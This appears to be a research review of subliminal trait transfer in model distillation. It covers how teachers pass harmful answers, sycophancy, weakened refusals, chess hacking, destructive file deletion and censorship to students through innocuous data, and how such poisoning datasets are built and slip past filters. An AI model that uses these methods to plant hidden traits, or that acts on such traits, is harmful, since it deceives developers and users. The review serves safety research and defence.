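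Distillation on ordinary messages could preserve a teacher's behavior on messages the student never trains on. Suppose the teacher's reply to a crisis message is a weighted sum of its replies to ordinary messages. A student that matches the ordinary replies will also match the crisis reply if the same weighted sum holds in the student. Golowich and colleagues found that such relationships overlap substantially between different models, but they did not train a student to test whether it inherits the teacher's behavior. Large weights would also turn small mismatches on the ordinary messages into larger ones on the crisis message.

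A second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), proves that an algorithm that can request logits for any text can efficiently learn a close copy of any model whose table is close enough to low rank. Two details limit how far a developer can rely on this. The proof needs the error to shrink quickly as the rank rises, but in OLMo2-1B the error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. The definition of "close enough" also averages over text, weighted by how often the model produces it, so a model could satisfy it while being badly wrong on one message in 50,000.

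Better evidence that these ties matter in training comes from logit-linear selection, a method that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reproduces and credits to Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026). It starts from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. A teacher model scores each pair twice, once without and once with an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic". The method keeps the pairs for which the instruction most increases the teacher's preference for the better answer. These pairs look unrelated to sycophancy, but training on them makes a student model more sycophantic, even when the student and teacher are from different model families. Presumably each pair shifts the student very slightly in the same direction, and these shifts accumulate.

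### What students inherit in practice

Two studies have tested how much of a teacher's behaviour a student takes on, and they seem to disagree. Ojha and colleagues tested whether students pick up properties that the transfer set could not have shown them. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to give the same answer when a picture's colours change, then distilled it using only pictures with normal colours. The teacher gave the same answer to both versions of a picture 92.5% of the time, a student trained without the teacher 71.3%, and the distilled student 82.1%, so distillation closed about half of the gap. The figure dropped considerably when they distilled from a teacher without the colour training, so the improvement came from the colour-trained teacher and was not a general benefit of distillation.

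Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) used a stricter test in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. They trained 4,189 models on images, sounds and text, and compared each distilled student with two controls. One started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned from the correct labels alone, in a different order. The other was distilled from a "teacher" that gave every answer the same probability. They counted a transfer only if the real student resembled its teacher significantly more than both controls did. By that standard, transfer was limited and inconsistent. In many of the image and sound experiments, the student of the uninformative teacher was the most accurate.

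| How the student resembles its teacher | Trained without the teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after a colour change (Ojha and colleagues) | 71.3% | 82.1% |
| Fooled by images designed to fool the teacher (Ojha and colleagues) | 44.2% | 48–52% |
| Same label as the teacher, small photographs (Mason-Williams and colleagues) | 84.7% | 84.9% |
| The same, with a teacher trained on distorted photographs (Mason-Williams and colleagues) | 80.4% | 86.4% |
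| Same next character as the teacher, Shakespeare (Mason-Williams and colleagues) | 75.4% | 81.8% |

The studies disagree mostly because they tested on different kinds of input. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared models on the kind of input the models had trained on, where the labels already push any competent student towards the teacher's answers and copying adds little. Ojha and colleagues also found little extra agreement on ordinary test images, but much more on sketches, outlines and other kinds of picture that neither model had trained on. A rare behaviour that the transfer set never exercises is closer to the case of unfamiliar pictures, because nothing else in the data determines what the student should do.

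Where students did become more like their teachers, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that they mainly picked up the teachers' mistakes, which the researchers regard as a safety concern. In the Shakespeare experiment, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, and by just over 2 where it was right. Part of this imbalance arises because a control student already shares most of the teacher's correct answers, so agreement on those has less room to rise. But the imbalance also fits the colour experiment, since distillation adds whatever is peculiar to the teacher, whether that is a good habit such as offering crisis help or a bad one such as flattery.

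The type of network also matters. When Ojha and colleagues distilled a transformer, the design behind today's language models, into an older kind of image network, images designed to fool the teacher fooled the student no more often than a network trained without the teacher. Neither study included a model that refuses requests. The closest is the Shakespeare model, which has six layers and a vocabulary of 65 characters.

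### Forecasting side effects from the data

Before a training run, a developer usually has the data and the original model, and wants to predict what training will change. People do this badly when they only read the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that look more or less like ordinary training data but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. When 21 machine-learning researchers read samples and guessed which behaviour a dataset would increase, they named a correct one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, partly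 because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets increased.

Most of these side effects depend more on the data than on the model. Ye and colleagues searched for them using a model with 1.7 billion weights. Of the datasets that raised a behaviour in that model, 72% also raised it in all five other models they tried, which came from two families. Among datasets that every automated reader had misjudged, 53% did so. The effects were often small, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

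One of their search methods uses the gradient formula. It trains a language model to rewrite ordinary examples and rewards each rewrite by how much a single training step on it would favour the unwanted behaviour. The method finds datasets that work, which suggests that the formula is more useful for picking out extreme examples than for ranking all of them, the task it failed in Jin and Ren's test.

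Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reached a similar result with insecure code. Fine-tuning on such code can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples with the gradients of those harmful answers. In a model from the Mistral family, a random insecure example was more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, but in a Qwen model this fell to 60.4%, where chance is 50%. These gradients came from models that already gave harmful answers, so the figures don't show whether gradients could have predicted the change beforehand. For a test closer to forecasting, they removed from a general training set the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. An automated attack succeeded up to 22% less often against models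 trained on the rest. The method is also practical for large datasets. After heavily compressing the gradients, Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

A developer without access to the weights has to predict from the text. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with over 5,000 questions of the form "would training this model on this dataset increase this kind of misbehaviour?" Given one case where it did and one where it did not, frontier models ranked the right one higher between 48% and 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. A simple statistical model reached 80% by combining four signals: how often that misbehaviour had emerged in other runs, how prone the model was to it before training, how coherently the data pushed towards it, and how strongly the data pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind. Its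 predictions depended mostly on the last two signals, which overlap, and most of all on the last.

That result, like the few patterns Jin and Ren found, suggests that training shifts many behaviours together. But a forecast based on it would fall short for the broadband company, because Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and their strongest signals depend on finding something corrupt in the data. Thousands of polite, accurate answers about bills would probably pass as harmless, even if training on them weakened the crisis reply.

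## Distilling from a related teacher: how a trait crosses through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) telling it to love owls. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, discarded any answer that contained anything else, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers. The copy never saw the system prompt, yet it named owls as its favourite animal substantially more often than the original model or a control copy trained on numbers the model had produced without the prompt.

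Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 number sequences per teacher and asking each student 50 questions, 100 times each. With the model's default system prompt, their best setting raised the share of answers preferring wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Besides animal preferences, a tendency to give harmful answers passed from teacher to student through numbers, and through worked maths solutions that Cloud and colleagues had filtered to keep only correct and harmless ones. Neither the researchers who read the data nor the language models they asked to check it could reliably detect the hidden traits. But numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student and not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

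An effect like this would help the broadband company, because the student might learn the crisis reply from messages about bills. How likely that is depends on why training on the numbers passes on the trait.

### Shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough step of gradient descent on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher, provided both started from the same weights. For squared error, the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's starting weights plus a small change Δ. For an input a, let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on a then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step to reduce half the squared difference moves the student's weights by

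η JᵀJΔ

and the inner product of that movement with Δ is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

This is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative, whatever a is. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small training step, Δ points in a direction that strengthens the trait, so the student's step either strengthens it too or leaves it unchanged. The two-weight example behaved this way for the same reason.

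Real training takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student no longer has the weights that the proof assumes. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the argument still holds later in training. The experiment uses Cloud and colleagues' digit classifier, which has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to copy only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The two sets of outputs can influence each other only through the earlier layers they share (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026).

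Over 100 runs, these students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Chance is about 10%. The gradient for copying the extra outputs pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Yet when Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of the gradient wherever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%. The students still learned to copy the extra outputs equally well, so the distillation loss did not show whether digit recognition had transferred.

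### What in the numbers carries the trait

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one might agree on nearly every number in a list and differ on one. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded those positions from the training loss, the transfer mostly disappeared, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). They also tested an earlier proposal that certain numbers are tied to certain animals in the model's output layer, so that making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. The trait still transferred when they trained only on numbers without such ties.

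Divergence tokens help explain why variety in the data matters. In *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng (2026) compared 40 passes over 10,000 number sequences with two passes over 25,800 different ones. The larger set produced more transfer in the settings that were slow to learn. A new sequence can add informative positions instead of revisiting the same few.

But in some models, the signal may not depend on position. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then built fake sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, ignoring the prompt and the preceding numbers. The fake sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. In earlier work on larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its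 answers removed most of the effect.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, show why a biased teacher's text must contain some signal. For an answer y to a prompt x, they define a preference gap:

G(x, y) = log P(y | trait prompt, x) − average of log P(y | neutral prompt, x)

where the average runs over several neutral system prompts. If the biased teacher wrote y, the expected value of G is the average KL divergence between the teacher's biased and neutral distributions. That is positive whenever the trait prompt changes what the teacher writes, even if the change only affects its choice of numbers.

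A single example's gap only weakly predicted how far one training step moved the student towards the trait, with a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. The signal builds up because it points the same way in many examples, while much of the rest cancels out.

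### A steering vector or an accident of the weights

A model's activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and a *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers added to them to push behaviour in some direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a trait prompt acts on the teacher largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations under the trait prompt and under a neutral prompt. When they removed this vector while the prompted teacher wrote the numbers used as training data, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, students did acquire it. Resetting a trained student's activations along the learned direction to their original values removed more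 than half of the trait behaviour.

This account also predicts which traits students will pick up. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer those whose vectors most changed a model's stated preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to a Qwen model did not change its preference, and the students did not learn the preference either.

On this view, numbers unrelated to a trait can transmit it because the same vector changes both what the model says about animals and, through quirks of that model's weights, which numbers it generates. A student that learns the vector to match the numbers also gets the animal preference. These quirks differ between models, and Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

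Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, emphasize the quirks more. They suggest treating the teacher as practically a random network when it writes numbers, so that prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar lists. If so, adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights should strengthen the effect. It did, by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. If the numbers had depended on learned associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect.

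Hadley and Gultepe's other results conflict with those of Blank and colleagues. Students of teachers biased by a steering vector learned that vector, but students of prompted teachers showed no sign of one. A vector trained directly on the prompted teachers' numbers also failed to produce the trait reliably. Some of this disagreement may come from the measurements, since Hadley and Gultepe took their reference vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the teacher's own trait prompt. This difference in measurement cannot explain why the directly trained vectors failed. The two groups also mostly used different models, which may matter.

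Some evidence also counts against the random-network picture. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, animals or cities and measured how the student's probability changed for every option in that category. Gains clustered among related traits. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of green more than that of emerald. In a Qwen model, transfer also tended to be stronger between traits that changed the teacher's number probabilities in similar ways, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.72. The numbers therefore retain some of the structure of the traits, which a random mapping would destroy.

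Another dispute is about the training method. Most of these experiments train a LoRA adapter, which changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. The adapter's *rank* is the number of columns in the first thin matrix, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at an intermediate rank and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw transfer only with adapters, and only with optimizers such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each weight.

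Later experiments contradict both restrictions. Feng chose the best learning rate for each rank instead of using one for all, and found transfer at every rank. Feng also found transfer with full fine-tuning, using up to a million number sequences. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. Transfer needs much more data with full fine-tuning.

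Nief and colleagues' student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% under an empty one. In one of Feng's runs, sampled answers almost never mentioned cats for the first thousand steps, even though the probability of "cat" was rising throughout. A test that samples answers under a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a crisis reply that the student has partly learned.

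### Which pairs of models pass traits on

Two models without a common base model can still be related if they began pretraining from the same random weights or were pretrained on the same text. Tang and colleagues separated these cases using families of small models that differ in one respect at a time. They had to pretrain some of the models themselves after finding that published models meant to have different initial weights had the same ones.

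The teachers learned to favour an animal and then wrote number sequences, which the students trained on. Each student had a matching control, trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
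| Pythia: data order, different initial weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: text, different initial weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |

The medians cover only the runs in which the student's probability for the animal was higher than in any control. Tang and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings to find out whether transfer was possible at all in each condition. If only a few combinations work, an average over all of them hides the successes. They therefore counted the runs above the highest control and checked whether chance could produce so many. With neither property shared, 5,010 Pythia runs were above the highest control, while chance alone would rarely produce more than 586.

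The median of 0.8 points overstates the typical gain for unrelated models, because 81% of those runs failed to beat the controls and the median of all runs lies among the failures. For the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median of 35.3 is close to the median of all runs. The true gap between the two conditions is therefore wider than the difference between 0.8 and 35.3.

Sharing initial weights helped the trait transfer a good deal in Pythia, but in OLMo, models that shared them did no better than models that shared nothing. The OLMo result doesn't contradict the proof by Cloud and colleagues, which assumes identical weights when distillation starts. By then, pretraining on different data had made the two models' weights different. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.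 There was hardly any such damage in OLMo.

Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pass on a trait as a teacher is separate from its ability to pick one up as a student. They paired Pythia models from different stages of pretraining in every combination. They explained 95–98% of the variation in transfer by multiplying a number for the teacher by a number for the student, with a correction for how close the two stages were. So if a trait fails to cross between two copies of one model, the same teacher might still pass it to another student.

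Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation on ordinary text, using the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a separate comparison of small models, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer was less hidden than in the number experiments. The biased teacher put words related to its preferred animal among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did, so the preference was visible in the probabilities even though the text never mentioned bears. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one.

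### Text, probabilities or scores

A developer also chooses what the student copies. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared the three main options in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using a harmful trait. They fine-tuned a teacher to give bad answers to one kind of request, such as requests for medical advice, then trained a student that started from the original aligned model. The prompts were harmless, and when the teacher wrote the answers, a filter removed any that looked misaligned. In on-policy distillation, the teacher gave only the probability it assigned to each token the student had chosen.

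The original Llama model gave coherent but misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time on average. The students' rates were:

| What the student copied | Everyday prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy scores | 67.2% | 24.5% |

With everyday prompts, the students moved 66–85% of the way from the original model to the teacher, compared with 23–33% with maths, even though the maths set had about six times as many examples. The everyday prompts were also more closely related to the trait, because they asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries, the kinds of task in which the teachers misbehaved.

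On-policy distillation transferred the trait even though the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. The teacher's scores on harmless text were enough to shift the student's behaviour elsewhere. When Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned answers before each update, which discarded 15–20% of its text, the final rate of misaligned answers was about the same as without the filter.

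They also tested teachers on answers written by another model. In Qwen3-14B, students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring misbehaved at an average rate of 52.8% when the teacher scored its own text, and 51.7% when it scored text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports-summary model was the teacher, the averages were 16.4% on its own text and 12.8% on the medical tutor's. The teacher therefore determined which misbehaviour the student picked up, while the choice of data mainly affected how much.

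The same methods also reduced misalignment. Askin and colleagues deliberately misaligned students, then distilled them from an aligned teacher on harmless everyday prompts. All three methods brought misalignment back close to the original model's level. This worked even on the harmful data that had misaligned the students, as long as the aligned teacher did the scoring. By contrast, students distilled from misaligned teachers never reached their teachers' rate of misalignment.

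The researchers suggest that this imbalance comes from the students' extensive safety training before the misalignment. These students were recovering behaviour they had recently shown, so the result is less encouraging for a student that never had the property. They also didn't strictly need a teacher, because fine-tuning on good answers to almost any one combination of topic and task had much the same effect. Answering a request for advice about money exercises the property of giving safe advice, so most of this restoration did not depend on unrelated data.

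### How much of a trait crosses

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's refusals by varying amounts and measured the effect on a student. They did this using the *refusal direction*, a direction in a model's activations that largely governs whether it refuses. To find it, they subtracted the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Subtracting more of this direction made the teacher comply more often with harmful requests. The teacher then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student from the same model was trained on the answers.

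They scored both models by *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies, and defined the transfer ratio as

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

A τ of 0 means that the student became no worse, and a τ of 1 means that it became worse by as much as the teacher did. For Qwen2.5, τ rose steadily from 0.32 to 0.61. As the teacher's rate of complying with harmful requests went from 23% to 59%, 83% and 92%, the student's went from 12% to 25%, 41% and 60%. Llama 2 had something like a threshold. A teacher with a 45% rate left its student at 5%, close to the control's 2%, but a teacher with a 94% rate left its student at 25%.

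König and colleagues think Llama 2's own alignment resisted the signal until the signal was strong enough. But the experiment used only 100 test requests and had no comparison with teachers steered in a random direction, so some of the damage may come from steering in general. The Qwen result is more worrying for developers, because even a moderate weakness in the teacher passed to the student through harmless data.

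How much of a trait a student acquires depends on more than how strongly its teacher shows it. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference for bears. Moving the preference from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher about as biased but substantially reduced how much of the preference its student acquired. Two teachers with the same score on a crisis-help test might therefore pass on different amounts of the trait it measures.

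Favourite animals are a poor stand-in for most safety behaviour, and Cloud and colleagues themselves described their traits as simplistic, according to Nature Asia. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried harder ones, using students with the same base model as their teachers:

- **Counting letters.** A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated everyday instructions. Students trained on its answers improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% correct, against the teacher's 95.2%.
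- **Imitating a random network.** The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a task that no pretraining text could contain. It explained 92% of the variation in those outputs, and its student 38%. A simple linear formula explains 27%. A student that copied only sampled text learned the answer format but nothing useful about the network.
- **Answering in French when the prompt contains a female name.** The teacher did this 95.5% of the time. After training on its number sequences, students did so 23.5% of the time, and never for male names or prompts without a name.
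- **Cheating at chess.** A teacher steered to hack the game wrote number sequences, and its students then attempted hacks in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

The French rule is probably the closest of these to the crisis reply, because the student has to learn a particular response to a particular situation when its data contain neither. The students did learn the rule, but they responded correctly only about a quarter as often as their teachers, even though they learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student that trained only on sampled numbers needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000 and peaked at 17%.

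These results also limit the steering-vector explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained a single vector directly on the random-network task, and it matched the student on the usual whole-number inputs. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, while the student still explained 29%. On letter counts above ten, which were not in the teacher's training, the best vector scored 0% and the student scored 11.1%. The students apparently learned something that one vector at one layer could not reproduce.

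The strongest letter-counting results came from training adapters only in the model's attention layers, which is not standard practice. Transfer failed between different base models. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers counted 9.5% of letters correctly, against 9.3% for its control, although it could learn to count letters when trained on that task directly.

### Traits the developer wants to keep

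The gradient argument applies equally to wanted and unwanted traits, but the experiments use a weaker test of transfer than a developer would. In the experiments, a trait counts as transferred if the student shows it more often than a control does. The broadband company needs its student to fail on at most 1% of crisis messages. A student that offered help in a quarter of them would be a striking success in the experiments but useless to the company.

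The company also wants a cheaper model, but a student with fewer weights than its teacher cannot start from the same weights, so it loses the condition under which traits transfer most reliably. When Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models of 160 and 410 million weights, only 18% of the number-sequence runs beat every control, and the median gain among those runs was 1.9 points. Copying the teacher's full probabilities should help such a student, as should broader prompts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that a wide range of subjects can make transfer between different models possible.

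The student may also learn something close to the property instead of the property. In 678 of the 900 cases that Zhao and Zhong examined, some other trait gained more than the one the teacher had. The company's student might similarly become more sympathetic in general without giving the number of a crisis line. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* raises a related doubt about the animal experiments. If every teacher likes its animal, nobody can tell whether the student has learned to like the animal or only to bring it up. For the company, a student that mentioned suicide more often but offered no help would be worse than one that had learned nothing.

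Developers who merge specialists have the opposite problem, because their teachers usually share a base model with the student. Traits should therefore cross easily, including ones that nobody checked. If a mathematics specialist lost some of its refusals during reinforcement learning, it would resemble König and colleagues' weakened teachers, and distilling from it on maths problems could pass on part of the loss. A text filter would not catch this, so the developer has to test each specialist's refusals before the merge.

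The company can test what its own distillation carries over by training a second student on the same messages, using an earlier version of the teacher that hadn't yet learned to give crisis help. If both students offer help equally often, the behaviour came from somewhere other than the teacher's crisis training.

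## Distilling on ordinary tasks: what happens to a student's safety behaviour

Companies usually distil into a small open assistant that already refuses some requests, training it to imitate a larger one on their own tasks. The student may gain safety behaviour from its teacher, lose some that it already had, or both. Testing only the finished model cannot distinguish these effects. If the broadband company's new assistant refuses 80% of harmful requests, it may have learned this from the teacher or kept most of its old refusals. To find out, the company has to test the student before and after distillation, and also test the teacher.

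### Learning caution from science questions

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether students pick up a teacher's attitude to risk from answers unrelated to risk. They made two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B, one cautious and one reckless, using 22 short situations, each with a cautious and a reckless ending. In one situation, a change carries a two per cent chance of injury. The cautious version learned to hold the change until the risk is gone, while the reckless version learned to treat two per cent as low enough to proceed.

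They checked the result with ManagerBench, a test in which the model runs some operation and must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original model avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. Accuracy on science questions and refusals of harmful requests did not change significantly.

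All three models then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and only to questions that all three could answer. The resulting data covered the same 7,000 or so questions for each teacher and contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained three small assistants on the answers. None shares a base model with the teacher, and two come from other developers (Ministral-8B from Mistral and Granite-4.1-8B from IBM). The table shows the share of ManagerBench scenarios in which each student avoided the harm.

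| Student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

Across three training runs, students of the two opposed teachers ended up an average of 23.2 points apart in Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 points apart in Granite, about three-quarters and three-fifths of the gap between the teachers, respectively. The largest gaps in any one run were 27.7 and 23.5 points. Some of the difference was general caution, since the harm-avoiding students also gave up their goal more often when only property was at risk.

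A second pair of teachers, made from Mistral-Small, had much less influence on their students. The two teachers differed by 26.8 points, but their students differed by 13.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 in Ministral and only 0.3 in Granite. Tang and Yen did not find out why.

Much of the signal was in the divergence tokens, which made up about 2% of the text. Most were ordinary words, such as "how" and "spread" for one teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the other. When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training loss, the gap fell to 19.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.5 in Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions had no such effect. Leaving out divergence tokens had a larger effect when the training data was number sequences, so worked science answers seem to carry the trait in other ways too.

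Paraphrasing did not remove the gap either. Tang and Yen had each of the three small models rewrite the teachers' answers, then trained all three on each set of rewritten answers. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still the more cautious one. The gap also remained under on-policy distillation, though it shrank to 7.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 in Granite.

Tang and Yen also tested refusals with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two standard collections of harmful requests. The choice of teacher made no consistent difference. But the two Qwen3 teachers complied with nearly the same share of HarmBench requests (5.5% and 5.0%), so this result provides little evidence on whether refusal behaviour can transfer between model families. Testing that would require teachers that refuse at different rates.

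### Censorship that stayed behind and a habit of deleting that did not

In July 2026, the company CTGT published a test in which a student model did not pick up its teacher's refusals. CTGT had used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, to teach finance to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by CTGT's founder as cgorlla, describes 152 pairs of questions that match a topic sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for the two kinds of topic differed by 45.45 points. For every distilled student, the difference was within one point of that of the model it started from.

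The training dataset was small and contained nothing about sensitive Chinese topics. A commenter quotes CTGT's write-up as listing 220 prompts, 176 training examples written by the student and 181 completions for ordinary fine-tuning. Semafor adds that the research covers only one pair of models and does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

Conmy (2026), in *open distillation of hereditary traits 1*, got the opposite result. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which actively lied in about 44% of its answers to questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student was the base model Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been trained as an assistant. It learned from the teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts, four of which a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. With those four removed, the student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, compared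 with 1% for the base model.

Conmy then added 660 prompts on China, which made up about 3% of the data. The denial rate fell to about 5% when an honest model wrote the answers and rose to 48% when Qwen wrote them. These prompts affected the denial rate more than all the other data did.

A trait can also transfer when the model acts through software tools. Dang, Xie and Younis (*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, April 2026) used 150 tasks where destructive actions, such as deleting a file or terminating an account, were appropriate to train a Llama model to prefer such actions. This teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, and a filter discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe". They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans.

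The test used ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the model could delete something or take a reversible action, such as archiving it. The student chose the destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%.

Part of this increase was unrelated to deletion. A student whose teacher had learned from random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, apparently because the training taught it to act at once instead of investigating. Dang and colleagues therefore built an environment in which the model could look things up first and its actions took effect. There, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible tools.

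The students still mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything. A test made only of clear prohibitions would therefore have missed the change.

Dang and colleagues could not find what passed the habit from teacher to student. The plans that survived filtering were, if anything, slightly more cautious in their choice of tools than the control's. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so which tasks survived may itself have carried information about the teacher. But larger models kept most of their data and still passed the habit on, so heavy filtering is not necessary for the habit to reach the student.

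### Why some traits cross

CTGT's explanation is that the teacher and student started from different weights. Dang and colleagues partly tested this by training a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans. The Qwen student's rate of destructive first actions rose by 9.3 points on average, compared with 34.3 points for the Llama student. This fits the idea that shared starting weights help behaviour transfer, although one of the three Qwen runs ended with a rate well below the original model's. But shared starting weights cannot be necessary, because the traits Tang and Yen studied and the censorship Conmy studied both transferred between model families.

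The amount of data may also explain why the results differ. CTGT used a few hundred examples, Tang and Yen thousands, and Conmy 20,000. But Dang and colleagues' three Llama students learned from only 64, 245 and 127 short plans. A small dataset evidently can be enough when the teacher and student share a base model, but none of these experiments varied the amount of data when the two were unrelated.

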